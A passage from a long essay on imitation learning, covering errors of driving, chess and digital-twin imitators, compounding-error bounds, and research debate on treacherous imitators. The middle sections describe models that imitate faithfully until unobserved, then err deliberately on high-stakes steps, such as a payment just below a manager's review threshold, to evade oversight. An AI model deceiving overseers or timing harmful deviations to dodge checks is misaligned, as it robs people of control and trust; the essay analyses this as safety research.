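The method does not measure how much depends on an action. It works in driving because a driver's action usually changes in response to something important on the road. In Dana's job, a change of action is a weaker sign of importance. If she pays forty invoices in a row and then emails a question about a courier bill, her action has changed but little depends on it. The demonstrator in the simulator drove very uniformly, at 35 km/h on straight roads and about 15 km/h in turns. A human driver adjusts the pedals more often, so copying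 the last action would probably score lower, and these experiments may exaggerate the problem.

Roboticists still use this kind of remedy. *Beyond State-as-Action* (2026) trains robots to insert cables, join connectors and transfer packages, and weights frames using the gap between the commanded state and the state the robot reached. Every frame has a weight of at least 1, so ordinary frames still count.

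### Chess programs that copy mistakes

*Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* (2020) introduced Maia, a set of nine networks, each trained on 12 million online chess games to predict the moves of players at one skill level. The best network predicted about 53% of moves, while versions of the engine Stockfish matched 33% to 41% and versions of Leela, another strong engine, matched at most 46%. Weakened versions of Stockfish and earlier versions of Leela did not resemble players of a particular level. A program can win and lose as often as a person and still choose quite different moves.

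Maia was less accurate when the person played a worse move. A player who blunders could often have blundered in several ways, so even a perfect imitator would give the actual blunder a low probability. Maia's lower accuracy on these moves may therefore not mean that its errors concentrate on consequential steps. Its accuracy also tended to rise with the gap in value between the best and second-best moves, since a large gap often means that the right move is obvious. Maia thus did well on many of the most pivotal moves in the game.

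Another experiment in the same paper comes closer to showing that an imitator neglects mistakes. The researchers trained a separate network to predict whether a player was about to blunder, which they defined as losing at least ten percentage points of winning probability. Half of the test cases were blunders, so guessing would be 50% accurate. The network was right 67.7% of the time when given only the board, and 71.7% when also given information such as the players' ratings and remaining time. The Maia networks did far worse when the researchers used them to predict blunders. Training them to predict the next move apparently captured less about when people blunder than can be learned from the positions.

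Later models imitate human players more accurately. *Maia-2* (2024) covers all skill levels with one network and outperforms the original Maia across most of the range of move quality. *Chessformer* (2026) describes its successor, Maia-3, which correctly predicted 57.1% of human moves in the paper's own tests. *Matilda* (2026) calls Maia-3 the most accurate predictor of human moves.

However, Dziwniel and Lu point out that the Maia programs never learn from severe time pressure, because their makers remove every position after a player first drops below 30 seconds. The original Maia's tests also left out moves by players with less than 30 seconds, so its accuracy figures couldn't reveal any weakness there. Filtering the data this way removed the moments when people make their worst mistakes.

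An imitator can learn those mistakes. In time trouble, Dziwniel and Lu's imitator without a clock blundered less often than humans, but the one with a clock blundered in 11.4% of positions, within 0.2 percentage points of the human rate. When they showed it a false clock with plenty of time left, its blunder rate in the same positions fell to 9.0%. With ample time, the imitator without a clock played slightly worse than humans, as one would expect if it had learned a compromise between hurried and unhurried play.

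Kumar S (2026), in *Otter*, found that previous moves also matter. Adding the last 20 moves raised accuracy by 5.2 percentage points over a network given only the position, and adding the clock raised it by another 2.4 points. Otter has only 15.3 million parameters, so too little computation probably doesn't explain all the errors of an imitator given only the position.

### What a chess imitator gains by looking ahead

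Imitators of strong players are weaker than the players themselves, and missing information doesn't explain why. *Modeling Strong and Human-Like Gameplay with KL-Regularized Search* (Jacob, Wu and colleagues, 2021) estimates that the strongest Maia is hundreds of rating points below the players it imitates. It is weaker than them at every speed except bullet chess, in which people have almost no time to calculate. Similarly, networks that imitate masters of the board game Go have reached only a mid-expert level.

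These imitators choose a move without examining what might follow, so Jacob and colleagues added a search. The program explores 50 continuations, starting with moves the imitator considers likely, and uses an estimate of who will win to decide which to pursue. A setting called c determines how closely the result stays to the imitator's original forecast. A high value lets the search make only small corrections, whereas a low value lets it pick the moves that look strongest. The results for the Maia trained on players rated 1900 to 1999 were:

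| Setting c | Human moves predicted | Log loss per move (nats) | Score against the version without search |
|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 53.2% | 1.440 | (50%) |
| 10 | 53.6% | 1.429 | 72% |
| 5 | 54.0% | 1.422 | 80% |
| 2 | 54.3% | 1.418 | 88% |
| 1 | 53.8% | 1.443 | 92% |
| 0.5 | 52.4% | 1.529 | 94% |

(The score counts a draw as half a win. Jacob and colleagues calculated the log loss from a smoothed version of the search results.)

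At c = 2, search lowered the log loss by only 0.022 nats per move, or less than 1 nat over a 40-move game. But the program with search scored 88% against the program without it, a lead of about 350 rating points.

Search improved predictions more for stronger players and longer games, which suggests that the lack of calculation explains part of the gap. A program that calculates should better predict people who calculate more or have more time to do so. The improvement was 0.2 percentage points for players rated around 1100, 0.5 for those around 1500 and 1.1 for those around 1900. For the strongest group, it was about 0.8 points in three-minute games, 1.7 in ten-minute games and 2.2 in games with 15 minutes plus 15 seconds a move.

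Jacob and colleagues did not directly test whether the imitator's errors fell on pivotal moves. They didn't report which moves the search changed, and a small rise in overall accuracy could be the net result of many changes for better and worse. They also measured strength against the original imitator rather than people. Zhang and colleagues did test their program, Allie, against people, and it came close to its opponents' strength by searching longer where people think longer.

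Too much search makes a program play less like a person. At c = 0.5, the program was stronger still but predicted fewer human moves than it did without search. This probably explains why *Aligning Superhuman AI with Human Behavior* reported that search reduced Maia's accuracy by 5 to 10 percentage points. Jacob and colleagues used different settings, which kept the program closer to the forecast of human moves.

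Some kinds of calculation also seem not to need an explicit search. *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that Maia-3 relies on later layers of its network when it imitates better players. If those layers compute some of what people work out by planning, removing them to save time might damage the imitation of experts first. This is a conjecture, because the later layers could instead store patterns that experts recognize at a glance.

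Imitating weaker players presents the opposite problem. The weakest Maia programs appear to be stronger than the people they imitate if they mostly choose the moves they rate most likely, because different players' mistakes average out. Depending on whom it copies, an imitator may therefore miss either a beginner's errors or the calculations an expert uses to avoid them.

Results from Diplomacy, a seven-player war game, weaken the case for skipped thinking as a general explanation. In the version without negotiation, Jacob and colleagues found that a program with a suitable search predicted human orders about as well as pure imitation did, but scored about 1.4 times as much in games against six copies of the imitator. Search improved the program's play without making it more humanlike, and prediction accuracy alone would not have revealed the improvement.

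### Simulated people who are too alike

Language models also stand in for people in surveys and experiments. A *digital twin* is a model given detailed information about one person and meant to answer as that person would. *Digital Twins as Funhouse Mirrors* (2025) compared twins with their human counterparts in 19 preregistered studies. According to *Answering the persona, not the person* (2026), the correlation between a twin's answers and the person's averaged only about 0.2, and the twins' answers varied less than people's did. The review also cites work in which twins reproduced the average effects in experiments but gave little information about which people differed from the average.

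A common accuracy score can reward this loss of variety. The score is 1 minus the average distance between the twin's answer and the person's, measured as a fraction of the scale's length. Suppose people's answers on a scale from 1 to 7 follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1.2. A twin that always gives the average answer is about 84% accurate. A set of twins whose answers follow the same bell curve but are matched to people at random is only about 77% accurate. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) therefore measures the spread separately, by dividing the standard deviation of the twins' answers by that of the humans'.

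The loss of spread can be severe. *Item-Mean Surrogates* (2026) cites an experiment by Aher and colleagues in which the middle half of the simulated answers were all identical, while the middle half of the human answers covered ranges from 108 to 884. A milder loss can still remove nearly all the unusual people. Suppose only people more than two standard deviations above the average on some trait, about 1 in 44, would complain to a regulator. If twins have the right average but half the spread, only about 1 in 32,000 will complain. A company could then forecast its customers' average satisfaction accurately and have no warning of the complaints.

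A twin's answers may vary too little even when the model has learned enough about unusual people. If the twin's information about a person supports a correlation of only 0.2 with that person's answers, the predictions that minimize squared error should have just a fifth of the human spread. A model that minimized log loss would predict a full distribution of answers, and random draws from that distribution would restore the variety. Part of the problem may therefore come from asking for a best guess, or from training after pretraining, which can move a model away from pure imitation. Richer data about each person help twins capture relative differences between people, but do not improve their match with people's exact answers.

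Language models can get the averages wrong as well as the spread. The review describes a "machine bias" whose direction varies unpredictably from topic to topic. It also cites a comparison of language models with 67,201 respondents in 74 countries, in which the models recovered most differences between demographic groups but only about half of the cultural dimensions.

In *Centaur*, Binz, Akata and colleagues (2024) trained a language model on people's choices in psychology experiments. Critics accept that the model predicts behavior but deny that this makes it a model of the mind. *Not Even Wrong* (2025) argues that Centaur would probably fit any data with enough statistical regularity, including data that didn't come from humans. *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS* (2026) adds that a system that thinks and one that doesn't can seem equivalent if researchers compare only their outputs.

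If an imitator will act, its label matters less than how it behaves in unfamiliar situations. Two processes that agree in every tested experiment may disagree in the next one. The criticism identifies a gap in the evidence, but it doesn't show that Centaur makes errors on unusual or important choices.

### Separating importance from rarity

| Imitator | Where the error appears | Do those steps decide outcomes? | Other possible explanation |
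|---|---|---|---|
| Car that sees recent images | When the demonstrator's action changes | Often | Changes are rare and hard to predict from past actions |
| Chess program without search | In lost games; nobody located the moves | Some must | The moves require more calculation |
| Chess program without a clock | In time trouble | Often | The program lacks information |
| Digital twin | In unusual answers | No outcome depends on them | Researchers may have asked for a best guess |

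The driving studies provide the best evidence that an imitator errs more often on pivotal steps. It does so because drivers tend to change what they are doing when something important happens, and those changes are hard to predict. The imitator would fail just as often on a harmless change that was equally hard to predict.

Chess could provide a cleaner test of whether the stakes have any effect of their own. A mistake that loses a knight can decide a level game but hardly matters to a player who is already two queens ahead. Researchers could match level and lopsided positions for rarity and difficulty, then compare how well an imitator reproduces human choices in each group. People may concentrate less when they are far ahead, so the comparison would also have to account for how predictable they are in each group. None of these chess studies made this comparison, so the question remains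 open.

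## Errors placed at important moments by the learned model itself

In the driving, chess and compression experiments, errors fell on pivotal steps when those steps were also hard, rare or missing some information. A learned model could also err on pivotal steps because of the goals it has learned. Researchers disagree about whether training produces such models. If it sometimes does, the relevant questions are where these models would err and how much their errors would add to the loss.

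### A planner with no horizon

David Krueger, a machine learning researcher, described the mildest case, which involves no deception, in *Imitation learning considered unsafe?* (2019). Krueger assumes that a flexible learner biased toward simple explanations and trained on human decisions should learn a good approximation of the process behind them, which involves planning, but probably won't get it exactly right. Krueger concludes that imitation might produce a planner whose aims differ from the person's. This planner could be dangerous because it would probably have instrumental goals, such as acquiring money or access, which help with almost any aim. In one version of the example, the person plans only a limited time ahead, but the learner infers a planner without that limit.

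Suppose Dana looks three years ahead. A supplier offers to cut its bills by $5,000 a year, permanently, in return for $30,000 now. Dana counts a saving of only $15,000 and refuses. A planner with no horizon accepts, because a permanent discount eventually repays any price. In general, if an option costs c now and brings in b a year, a planner that looks H years ahead accepts it when

b·H > c

The two planners therefore disagree when the payback time, c/b, is longer than Dana's horizon. They agree about ordinary invoices, since paying on time makes sense in both the short and long run. The errors fall on decisions with lasting effects, many of which are pivotal. If the bank offers Dana administrator rights over all the company's accounts, she may decline because the paperwork would take a week. A planner with no horizon would accept, because the rights stay useful indefinitely.

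Such errors can add very little to the average loss and still add enough to the total for a learner to correct them. Suppose Dana's log contains three long-term offers, she refused them all, and the planner with no horizon gave each refusal a probability of 5%. That adds about 9 nats in total, but only 0.0003 nats per request over 30,000 requests, which is too little to notice in the average. Those 9 nats equal a difference of about 13 bits between the two planners, so a learner that compares them on the whole log will include Dana's horizon if describing it takes 10 bits. With only two such offers, the difference is about 9 bits, and the learner leaves the horizon out. The error is therefore most likely to survive where the log contains few long-term choices, or where the imitator gets options that Dana never had.

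Krueger lists three possible replies. First, the person may know things about the context that the imitator doesn't, so the learned solution may look very different. This isn't necessarily reassuring, because the simulated cars that repeated their own last action had also learned something very different from driving. Second, the mistakes may be fairly harmless. This is plausible for a planner that looks four years ahead instead of three, but less so for one with no limit. Third, developers could restrict the learner to models that can't plan, but they would lose whatever the demonstrator's planning achieved. The chess programs that imitate people without search are hundreds of rating points weaker than the people they imitate. Krueger was very uncertain about how much the problem matters.

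### One wrong step in a long record

A treacherous model predicts the demonstrator correctly except at moments it chooses, when it deliberately errs. For example, a treacherous copy of an honest model of Dana might differ from it on a single request, where the copy moves a share q of the probability from what Dana would do to paying a thief. If that request is in the log, the copy's likelihood is 1 − q times that of the honest model. With q at 10%, a learner that started with even odds between the two would now favor the honest one by 10 to 9. That is a difference of 0.15 bits, less than the penalty for making a program one bit longer. Averaged over the whole log, the difference is about 3.5 millionths of a nat per request.

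If a model assigns probability 1 to Dana paying the thief and she doesn't, its likelihood falls to zero and the learner discards it. A competent treacherous model would therefore match the honest model's predictions until Dana has stopped recording her decisions, so the two would have exactly the same likelihood however long the log is. Other errors shrink as data accumulates, but the data can't reveal this one before it happens. Even then, the data won't show it if the imitator is acting in Dana's place, because nobody records what she would have done.

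Because log loss doesn't depend on the stakes, the model can also choose the most damaging request without increasing its log loss. With the invented costs used earlier for Dana's desk, an error on a random request costs the company about $150 on average. A treacherous model that waits for a $400,000 payment could therefore do about 2,700 times as much damage with the same log loss.

### Seven million human samples

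Enough checks against a real person would expose a model that spreads small errors over many decisions, but the number needed can be enormous. In *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal*, Yudkowsky imagines a huge organization of imitated humans who send each other a quadrillion messages. An attacker who has a chance to replace a billion of them, or one in a million, can corrupt the final output.

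A predictor that gives the false messages some probability has to take it from the real ones. In Yudkowsky's example it takes 0.0001%, so each sample of what a real human writes multiplies the odds in favor of the bad predictor by 1 − 10⁻⁶. After n samples, the odds have shrunk by a factor of about

exp(−n / 1,000,000)

A million samples give odds of only 2.7 to 1 against the bad predictor, and seven million give about 1,100 to 1. Each sample is a full day of a person's thinking, so seven million samples amount to about 19,000 years of work.

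Yudkowsky then doubles the figure to 14 million samples, to eliminate bad predictors that gain an advantage by luck. With a million bad predictors, some can gamble on random events. If they bet on ten coin flips in every possible way, about a thousand of them will get all ten right and gain an advantage of about 1,000 to 1. Yudkowsky suspected, but wasn't sure, that the requirement might even be 14 million samples for each bad predictor.

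Christiano's best guess was that, under plausible assumptions, a constant number of samples per bad predictor would be enough. He called the problem mathematically tricky but not frightening compared with others in alignment. If that constant is about one, a million bad predictors would require about a million samples, instead of the 14 trillion Yudkowsky thought might be needed.

The difference depends largely on where the samples come from. Yudkowsky's total assumes that each sample provides a millionth of a nat of evidence, which is roughly what messages drawn at random would provide. Suppose instead that software finds a message on which an honest and a treacherous predictor disagree sharply, and the treacherous one assigns only a 1% probability to what the person writes. One such sample gives odds of about 100 to 1 in favor of the honest predictor, and two give about 10,000 to 1.

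Yudkowsky doubted that anyone could find those messages, because comparing two predictors seemed to require a table of probabilities for every possible message. That objection is weaker for language models, because they give probabilities one token at a time, and software can compare two models at each token without listing every message. The comparison still requires an honest predictor, and it has to include the contexts where the errors occur.

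### Whether treacherous models crowd onto the same moments

If an imitator considers many models at once, differences between their predictions can expose treacherous models. *Fully General Online Imitation Learning* (Cohen, Hutter and Nanda, 2021) describes an imitator that asks the demonstrator for help when its models' predictions differ. Michael Cohen presented the design in a 2021 forum post, *Formal Solution to the Inner Alignment Problem*, and debated Christiano in the comments about when treacherous models would err.

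A single question to Dana can expose a million plausible treacherous models if they all err on the same request, but it could take a million questions if each errs on a different one.

Cohen expected treacherous models to choose the same moments, because some moments are much more valuable than others. Spreading out would help the models as a group by exhausting Dana's patience, but a model that moved to a less important moment would lose some of its own impact and gain nothing.

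Christiano replied that a moment isn't valuable if many models choose it for their errors. If the chance of discovery is 99.99% at that moment and small at one that fewer models choose, a competent model errs at the second. Cohen had pointed out that competing firms can drive their own profits to zero. Christiano answered that if firms had many countries to sell in, so many would not enter the most attractive one that nobody could make money there.

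A simple calculation suggests that both are partly right. Let h be the value of an error to a treacherous model if it succeeds, and c the chance that someone discovers it, and suppose that c rises as more models choose the same moment. Models have a reason to move until h·(1 − c) is the same at every moment in use. If v is that common value, then

c = 1 − v/h

Suppose a treacherous model can gain $4,000 from an uncrowded request. Models will then crowd onto a $40,000 request until the chance of discovery reaches 90%, and onto a $400,000 request until it reaches 99%. The most important moments attract the largest number of treacherous models, as Cohen expected. But each model's expected gain is still $4,000, so crowding doesn't make treachery pointless.

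Christiano derived a rough minimum for the damage in a similar way. If the imitator can ask a billion questions and faces a billion competent treacherous models, the loss is at least as bad as the billionth-best opportunity for treachery, because otherwise one of the models has failed to find a better opportunity. This minimum is zero for Dana's desk, which gets 10,000 requests a year, but the billionth-best opportunity could still be serious for a system that makes trillions of decisions.

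Cohen, posting as michaelcohen, objected that the imitator doesn't have to guess in advance which billion moments are the most dangerous, because the models make their predictions first and any serious disagreement among them prompts a question. If a treacherous model errs while the honest one still has enough weight, it only triggers a question and is exposed. Each treacherous model does better by waiting until others have used up the questions, so none gains by erring first.

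Evan Hubinger, another alignment researcher, suggested that the treacherous models could all imitate perfectly until the honest model was no longer under consideration, and then all err at once. Cohen replied that the imitator can keep enough models under consideration that the honest one never drops out. He also doubted that the models could cooperate, since they don't interact and any model that didn't wait would benefit just as much from the others waiting. Another commenter, Ofer, thought cooperation might not require a bargain, because a model might prefer another treacherous model's success to its own near-certain failure. Cohen granted that some models would have such preferences but expected those models to have little weight.

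Cohen's position is strong as long as the honest model keeps enough weight. But most imitators in use are single networks that don't request help, and Christiano expects efficient learners to run a single hypothesis most of the time. A treacherous model running alone doesn't have to avoid disagreeing with other models. It only has to get past the company's ordinary safeguards. If a manager reviews every payment above $100,000, the best time for such a model to make an error may be on a payment of $99,000. The errors would then fall on the most damaging of the unchecked steps, which may not be the most important steps overall.

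### Which model is shorter

A treacherous model that has not yet deviated fits the log as well as the honest model does, so the learner's choice between them depends on their prior weights. With a simplicity prior, those weights depend on the models' lengths.

Cohen's best estimate was that the honest model is shorter than a treacherous one. A treacherous model has to work out what Dana would do and also decide when and how to depart from it. Removing the second part leaves a program that is honest and apparently simpler.

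Christiano objected that part of a program can take more bits to write down than the whole. For example, a short program might generate and run a simulation of a person that would take far more bits to write out directly. He suspects that a treacherous model gets its advantage by reasoning with a better prior than the learner's, which lets it infer what the person is like from less information.

One reply is that an honest model could use the same shortcut. Christiano considers this step central. He says that if it always works, the simplest model is good enough and nobody needs a further solution.

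A tiny difference in length would give the shorter model a large advantage. Christiano points out that if the models are a trillion bits long, it would not be surprising if the honest one needed 100 bits more. That is one ten-billionth of its length, but each extra bit halves a model's prior weight, so the shortest treacherous model would start with 2¹⁰⁰ (about 10³⁰) times the weight of the honest one. At Yudkowsky's rate of a millionth of a nat per sample, it would take about 69 million human samples for the honest model to reach equal weight. If the treacherous model makes no errors in the samples, the honest model will never catch up, however many samples there are.

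A treacherous model that outweighs the honest one is less of a problem for an imitator that asks questions. Cohen noted that one treacherous model with a thousand times the honest model's weight still takes only one question to expose. Many such models would be a problem, and Christiano thinks a 100-bit advantage implies roughly 2¹⁰⁰ of them, because anyone could lengthen the shortest one with arbitrary extra bits. Cohen accepted this but wasn't convinced that the honest model is longer. Neither derived the difference in length, and an intuition about which model is simpler can hardly settle a difference of one part in ten billion.

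### A charge for watching and waiting

A runtime penalty's effect on treacherous models depends on how the penalty grows with running time. The logarithmic penalty described earlier removes only the slowest ones, because it adds just one bit each time the running time doubles. A treacherous model that spends as long looking for the right moment to err as it does predicting Dana loses one bit of its 100-bit advantage. A model that is short only because it computes for an enormous time, for instance by simulating a whole world until someone like Dana appears in it, would lose the whole advantage if that took 2¹⁰⁰ times as long as predicting her directly.

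A fixed penalty per operation accumulates with each request. Suppose again that the penalty is one bit per 100 million operations, and that the treacherous model uses a million operations per request to decide whether to act treacherously. The penalty is then 0.01 bits per request, which cancels the model's 100-bit advantage after 10,000 requests, or one year of Dana's work. If the model uses only 1,000 operations per request, the advantage lasts for 1,000 years.

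The treacherous models that survive a flat penalty are therefore those with crude triggers, such as a payment above $50,000 or a particular date. Their errors would fall on obviously important moments, which the company can guard more easily than subtle ones. But the penalty also removes slow checks from honest imitators, such as Dana's search for duplicate invoices, so raising it to discourage treachery will cause more omissions.

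A penalty on computation could favor either keeping or dropping Dana's three-year limit in Krueger's planner. If the planner searches through possible futures, looking further ahead takes more computation, so the penalty favors keeping the limit. If it uses a rule of thumb instead, such as always preferring more money and access, dropping the limit could make it faster.

A conventional neural network does the same amount of computation on every request, so a penalty on computation has no direct effect on it. Cohen and Hutter think training would still remove a treacherous part of the network that waits for an important moment to cause an error. During training, that part is useful only for approving the answer from the part that imitates the human, and a constant could do that just as well. Training should therefore replace it with something simpler or use its parameters to improve the predictions.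 They admit that this argument depends on the network's architecture and is not conclusive. It also doesn't apply if the treacherous part contributes to the predictions in some other way.

### The case that imitation is safe

Cohen and Hutter published their full defense of imitation in *AI Magazine* in November 2025. Their argument for it is still that taking over the world and accepting extinction would be a very poor imitation of a human. They say anyone who expects an advanced imitator to do so should justify every step of the story very carefully.

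Anyone could tell such an imitator from a human after the takeover, but a good score in training does not show that the imitator would never begin one. A takeover might involve 10,000 steps that a human would not take, and log loss would count only the chance of taking the first. A 1% chance of starting a takeover at some point in a run adds just 0.01 nats to the total loss for that run.

Besides the point about the complexity of exceptions, they answer Krueger by arguing that human planning looks nothing like optimal planning. People spend hours on the wording of a paper or make ever smaller chips, but nobody has taken over the world to make sure of finishing a task. Human records therefore give a learner no reason to confuse the two. They also consider whether a learner might settle on a wrong model that is only a small edit away from the right one. They reply that learners judge models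 by their fit to the data, so an advanced learner will probably make the edit.

This works well against a planner that is ruthless about everything, because it would mispredict ordinary invoices. It works less well against Krueger's original example, where the planner differs from Dana only on long-term choices. The learner will make the small edit if the log contains enough of those choices, but two were not enough in the calculation above.

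Christiano argues that a good predictor has to give significant weight to many complex models of the world, and that some of those models contain intelligent beings who suspect that a predictor is simulating them. These beings could broadcast something that matches Dana's log, so that the predictor comes to rely on them. They could then insert well-timed mistakes that lead to an AI being built to serve their interests. Cohen and Hutter note that Christiano considers this possible for future systems, but not likely.

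The predictor has to specify where in the world its data comes from, as well as how the world works. Beings who want influence would broadcast data only from important and exploitable places. If one place in a million qualifies, this saves about 20 bits in specifying the location. Cohen and Hutter reply that a hypothesis could save the same 20 bits without the beings by directly specifying that the data comes from an important and exploitable place. The beings would also have to be willing to put resources into the scheme without ever learning whether it worked. Cohen and Hutter add that if the hypothesis with the beings were simpler, people should believe something similar about their own lives.

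That reply is persuasive if a program can define "important and exploitable" briefly. In Christiano's story, the beings work out which places matter, so the predictor needs no definition. If the definition takes 50 bits and describing a world that produces such beings takes only 40, the explanation containing the beings would be shorter, so the predictor would favor it. Vanessa Kosoy, an alignment researcher, came to agree with Christiano in the 2021 debate that a hypothesis of this kind could greatly shorten the description of where the data comes from.

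Responses to a 2024 preprint of Cohen and Hutter's article mostly challenged the positive argument. Matthew Barnett agreed that imitation is probably safe but found the reasoning weak. He argued that nobody has taken control of humanity because nobody has been able to, so history is little evidence of what people would do with that power. He would be surprised if fewer than 10% of people wanted $10 trillion without the broad consent of others, assuming they could get it and spend it. Vasco Grilo replied that a person with $10 million has little reason to take large risks for more. He also argued that people usually gain power gradually, so an imitator that gained it suddenly would be a bad imitation.

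Geoffrey Miller objected that some people do want human extinction, and that a system could imitate them. This would be accurate imitation rather than an error, because a system that imitates many writers and draws its behavior at random should occasionally act like the worst of them. Cohen and Hutter argue only that such people are very rare, but a company that runs millions of copies will still draw them regularly.

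Barnett expects imitation to be safe because he thinks it probably won't give AI systems godlike powers, though he considers it unwise to rely on their weakness in the long run. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) gives reasons to doubt that imitators will stay weak. Developers train them on almost all written text instead of on one person, so they can draw on more knowledge than any human has. They can also use software tools, search through possibilities much faster than people can, and perhaps copy themselves. An imitator with those advantages would face choices that no demonstrator has had, so the training data would contain no examples of how a person handles such choices.

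## How errors grow along a sequence of imitated steps

Over a long run of imitated steps, the harm from one error depends on whether the imitator can recover, and therefore on which steps it gets wrong.

### One slip can spoil the rest of a run

Suppose Dana's imitator posts a payment to the wrong supplier's account. The balances stop matching, reminders arrive that Dana would never have received, and the imitator has to handle a situation that doesn't appear in her log. Ross and Bagnell (2010) proved in *Efficient Reductions for Imitation Learning* that the resulting loss can grow with the square of the number of steps.

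Let a run have T steps, each with a cost between 0 and 1, and let e be the imitator's average error rate in the states the demonstrator visits. Until its first error, the imitator is in states that the demonstrator would also have reached. The chance that the first error comes at step t is therefore at most eₜ, the error rate at that step on the demonstrator's runs. At worst, everything from then on goes wrong, at a cost of T − t + 1. Adding up the steps gives

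extra cost ≤ Σₜ eₜ · (T − t + 1) ≤ T · Σₜ eₜ = T²e

If Dana's desk handles 100 requests a week and the error rate is 0.1%, the imitator makes an error in about one week in ten. But the bound allows an average of up to ten spoiled requests a week.

Evenly spread errors can add only about half of T²e to the total loss, because later errors affect fewer remaining steps. To reach the full amount, an imitator has to make all its errors on the first step, with probability T·e, and each error has to ruin the entire run. Ross and Bagnell's worst-case example has exactly the same loss as such an imitator. The worst case of the classic result on compounding errors is therefore one in which errors concentrate on a single pivotal step.

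Compounding can also come from errors that look trivial. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, cite an example by Kääriäinen in which a program predicts each item in a sequence from the previous one. If the program tracks whether a running count is odd or even, for example, one slip makes every later answer wrong until another slip cancels it. If it errs 0.1% of the time when the previous answer is correct, Kääriäinen's formula gives about 284 wrong answers in 1,000 steps, while someone who tested each step separately would expect one.

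### Corrections on the imitator's own states

One remedy is to show the imitator what the demonstrator would do in the situations that the imitator's mistakes lead to. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell developed an algorithm for this called DAgger (Dataset Aggregation). The imitator first trains on the demonstrator's records. It then does the job while software records every state it reaches, and the demonstrator labels each state with the right action. The imitator retrains on the old and new examples together, and the process repeats.

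The benefit depends on how well the demonstrator could recover from an error. Let u be the most that one wrong action can add to the total cost if the demonstrator takes over immediately afterwards. If e is now the error rate in the states the imitator itself reaches, the extra cost is at most

u · T · e

With u = 3, the bound in the earlier example falls from 10 spoiled requests a week to 0.3. Ross and colleagues proved that DAgger comes close to this bound, where e is the error rate of the best single policy on the states DAgger collected. The number of training rounds DAgger needs grows roughly in proportion to u·T.

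Their proof contains an exact formula that is more informative than the bound. For each step, the formula uses the change in total cost if the imitator acts at that step instead of the demonstrator, with the demonstrator taking every later step. The extra cost of the whole run is the sum of these changes, averaged over the states the imitator reaches. Each change measures how consequential the error was, so a harmless error adds nothing however often it happens, but a payment to a thief adds its full amount because Dana can't get the money back even by taking over afterward.

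The bound u·T·e replaces all of these differences with the largest one. A single irreversible action anywhere in the job can therefore make u as large as T, which makes the bound quadratic in T again. DAgger can teach an imitator to recover only from errors that are reversible.

### What log loss changes

For years, these results made plain records of a demonstrator look much less useful than corrections. Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, showed that the disadvantage can disappear if the learner minimizes log loss. (Behavior cloning is the usual name for learning to imitate from records alone.)

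Their clearest result has four assumptions. The demonstrator always does the same thing in the same state. The true demonstrator is among the learner's hypotheses, which is realizability. Each hypothesis is a single set of rules for the whole run, as in a language model, instead of separate rules for each step. And the total reward from a run lies between 0 and R. With M hypotheses and n complete recordings, the imitator then loses at most

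8R · ln(2M/δ) / n

with probability at least 1 − δ. The length of the run does not appear. With 1,000 hypotheses, 1,000 recordings, δ = 5% and a job that simply succeeds or fails, the success rate drops by at most 8.5 percentage points, whether the job takes ten steps or ten thousand.

The proof uses the chance, x, that the imitator and the demonstrator disagree at least once during a run. They are in the same states until they first disagree, so x is the same whichever of them is acting. The imitator loses at most R·x.

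This argument works only if x is small over the whole run, which a small error rate per step doesn't ensure. Independent errors at 0.1% per step produce at least one disagreement in 63% of 1,000-step runs. A learner that only counts mistakes gets a guarantee on its error rate per step, and longer recordings don't improve it. Log loss adds up over a recording, so a learner that minimizes it compares hypotheses by the probability they assign to the entire run. In terms of the total divergence K from earlier, x is at most 1 − exp(−K). Given only the average error rate, T²e is still the right bound.

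A guarantee on x would be valuable because it covers the pivotal steps even if no one knows which they are. But Dana acts partly at random, and Foster and colleagues found that random demonstrators are harder to copy. For such demonstrators, the main term of the bound on the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/√n, where n is the number of recordings, so a hundred times as many recordings reduce it only tenfold. If the possible harm also grows in proportion to the length of the run, T, the number of recordings needed can grow with T². Foster and colleagues proved that no learner can avoid this in the worst case.

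The size of that term depends on how much the demonstrator's random choices affect the outcome. If Dana is unpredictable only in how she words her emails, the term is close to zero. If she phones about some changes of bank details but not others, for no visible reason, the term may be large, which would make her harder to imitate.

In experiments by Foster and colleagues, imitators of a simulated walking robot and of a program playing an Atari game lost no more of the available reward on long runs than on short ones. Results for language generation were broadly similar but less clear-cut. Foster and colleagues still think that the instabilities other researchers have reported, such as imitators confusing causes with side effects, probably occur in practice. They consider the usual theoretical assumptions too coarse to explain these instabilities.

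### Small errors that multiply

These guarantees assume that the imitator can often choose exactly the action the demonstrator would. That is possible with Dana's four options or a language model's list of tokens, but a robot that sets the force of a motor will always be slightly off. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) proved that such deviations can grow exponentially with the length of the run. If each step enlarges a deviation by 10%, it is nearly 14,000 times as large after 100 steps.

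This can happen even if the demonstrator is smooth and predictable and the physical system settles by itself after a disturbance. The proof uses two possible systems that the learner can't tell apart using its recordings. The corrections that steady one of them make the other swing more and more widely. Doing nothing would be safe in both systems, but it would be a poor imitation. Any smooth, deterministic imitator that copies the recordings well will destabilize one of the two. In a simulation of such a system, all the learned imitators eventually did worse than both a controller that did nothing and one that acted at random.

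More complicated imitators can escape this result. Simchowitz and colleagues found that committing to several actions at a time (action chunking) helps, as does drawing actions from a flexible distribution. Demonstrations that cover a wide enough range of situations also avoid the problem. *Action Chunking and Exploratory Data Collection Yield Exponential Improvements in Behavior Cloning* (2025) develops action chunking and wider-ranging data as remedies. But if the physical system is unstable, no method that learns from recordings alone can rule out exponential growth in errors.

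This kind of compounding is almost the opposite of concentration. The harm comes from a feedback loop that amplifies ordinary errors, so no single action needs to be decisive.

### Ten pivotal steps in a thousand

If each step fails with probability e, errors are independent, and every error is fatal, an AI agent will complete n steps with probability (1 − e)ⁿ. This is the basis of a popular argument about AI agents, but the formula doesn't apply to a 1,000-step job in which only ten steps are pivotal and the imitator can repair any error on the other 990.

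| Where the errors fall | Average error rate | Success according to (1 − e)ⁿ | Actual success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% on every step | 1% | 0.004% | 90% |
| 50% on each pivotal step, independently | 0.5% | 0.7% | 0.1% |
| All ten pivotal steps in half of the runs | 0.5% | 0.7% | 50% |

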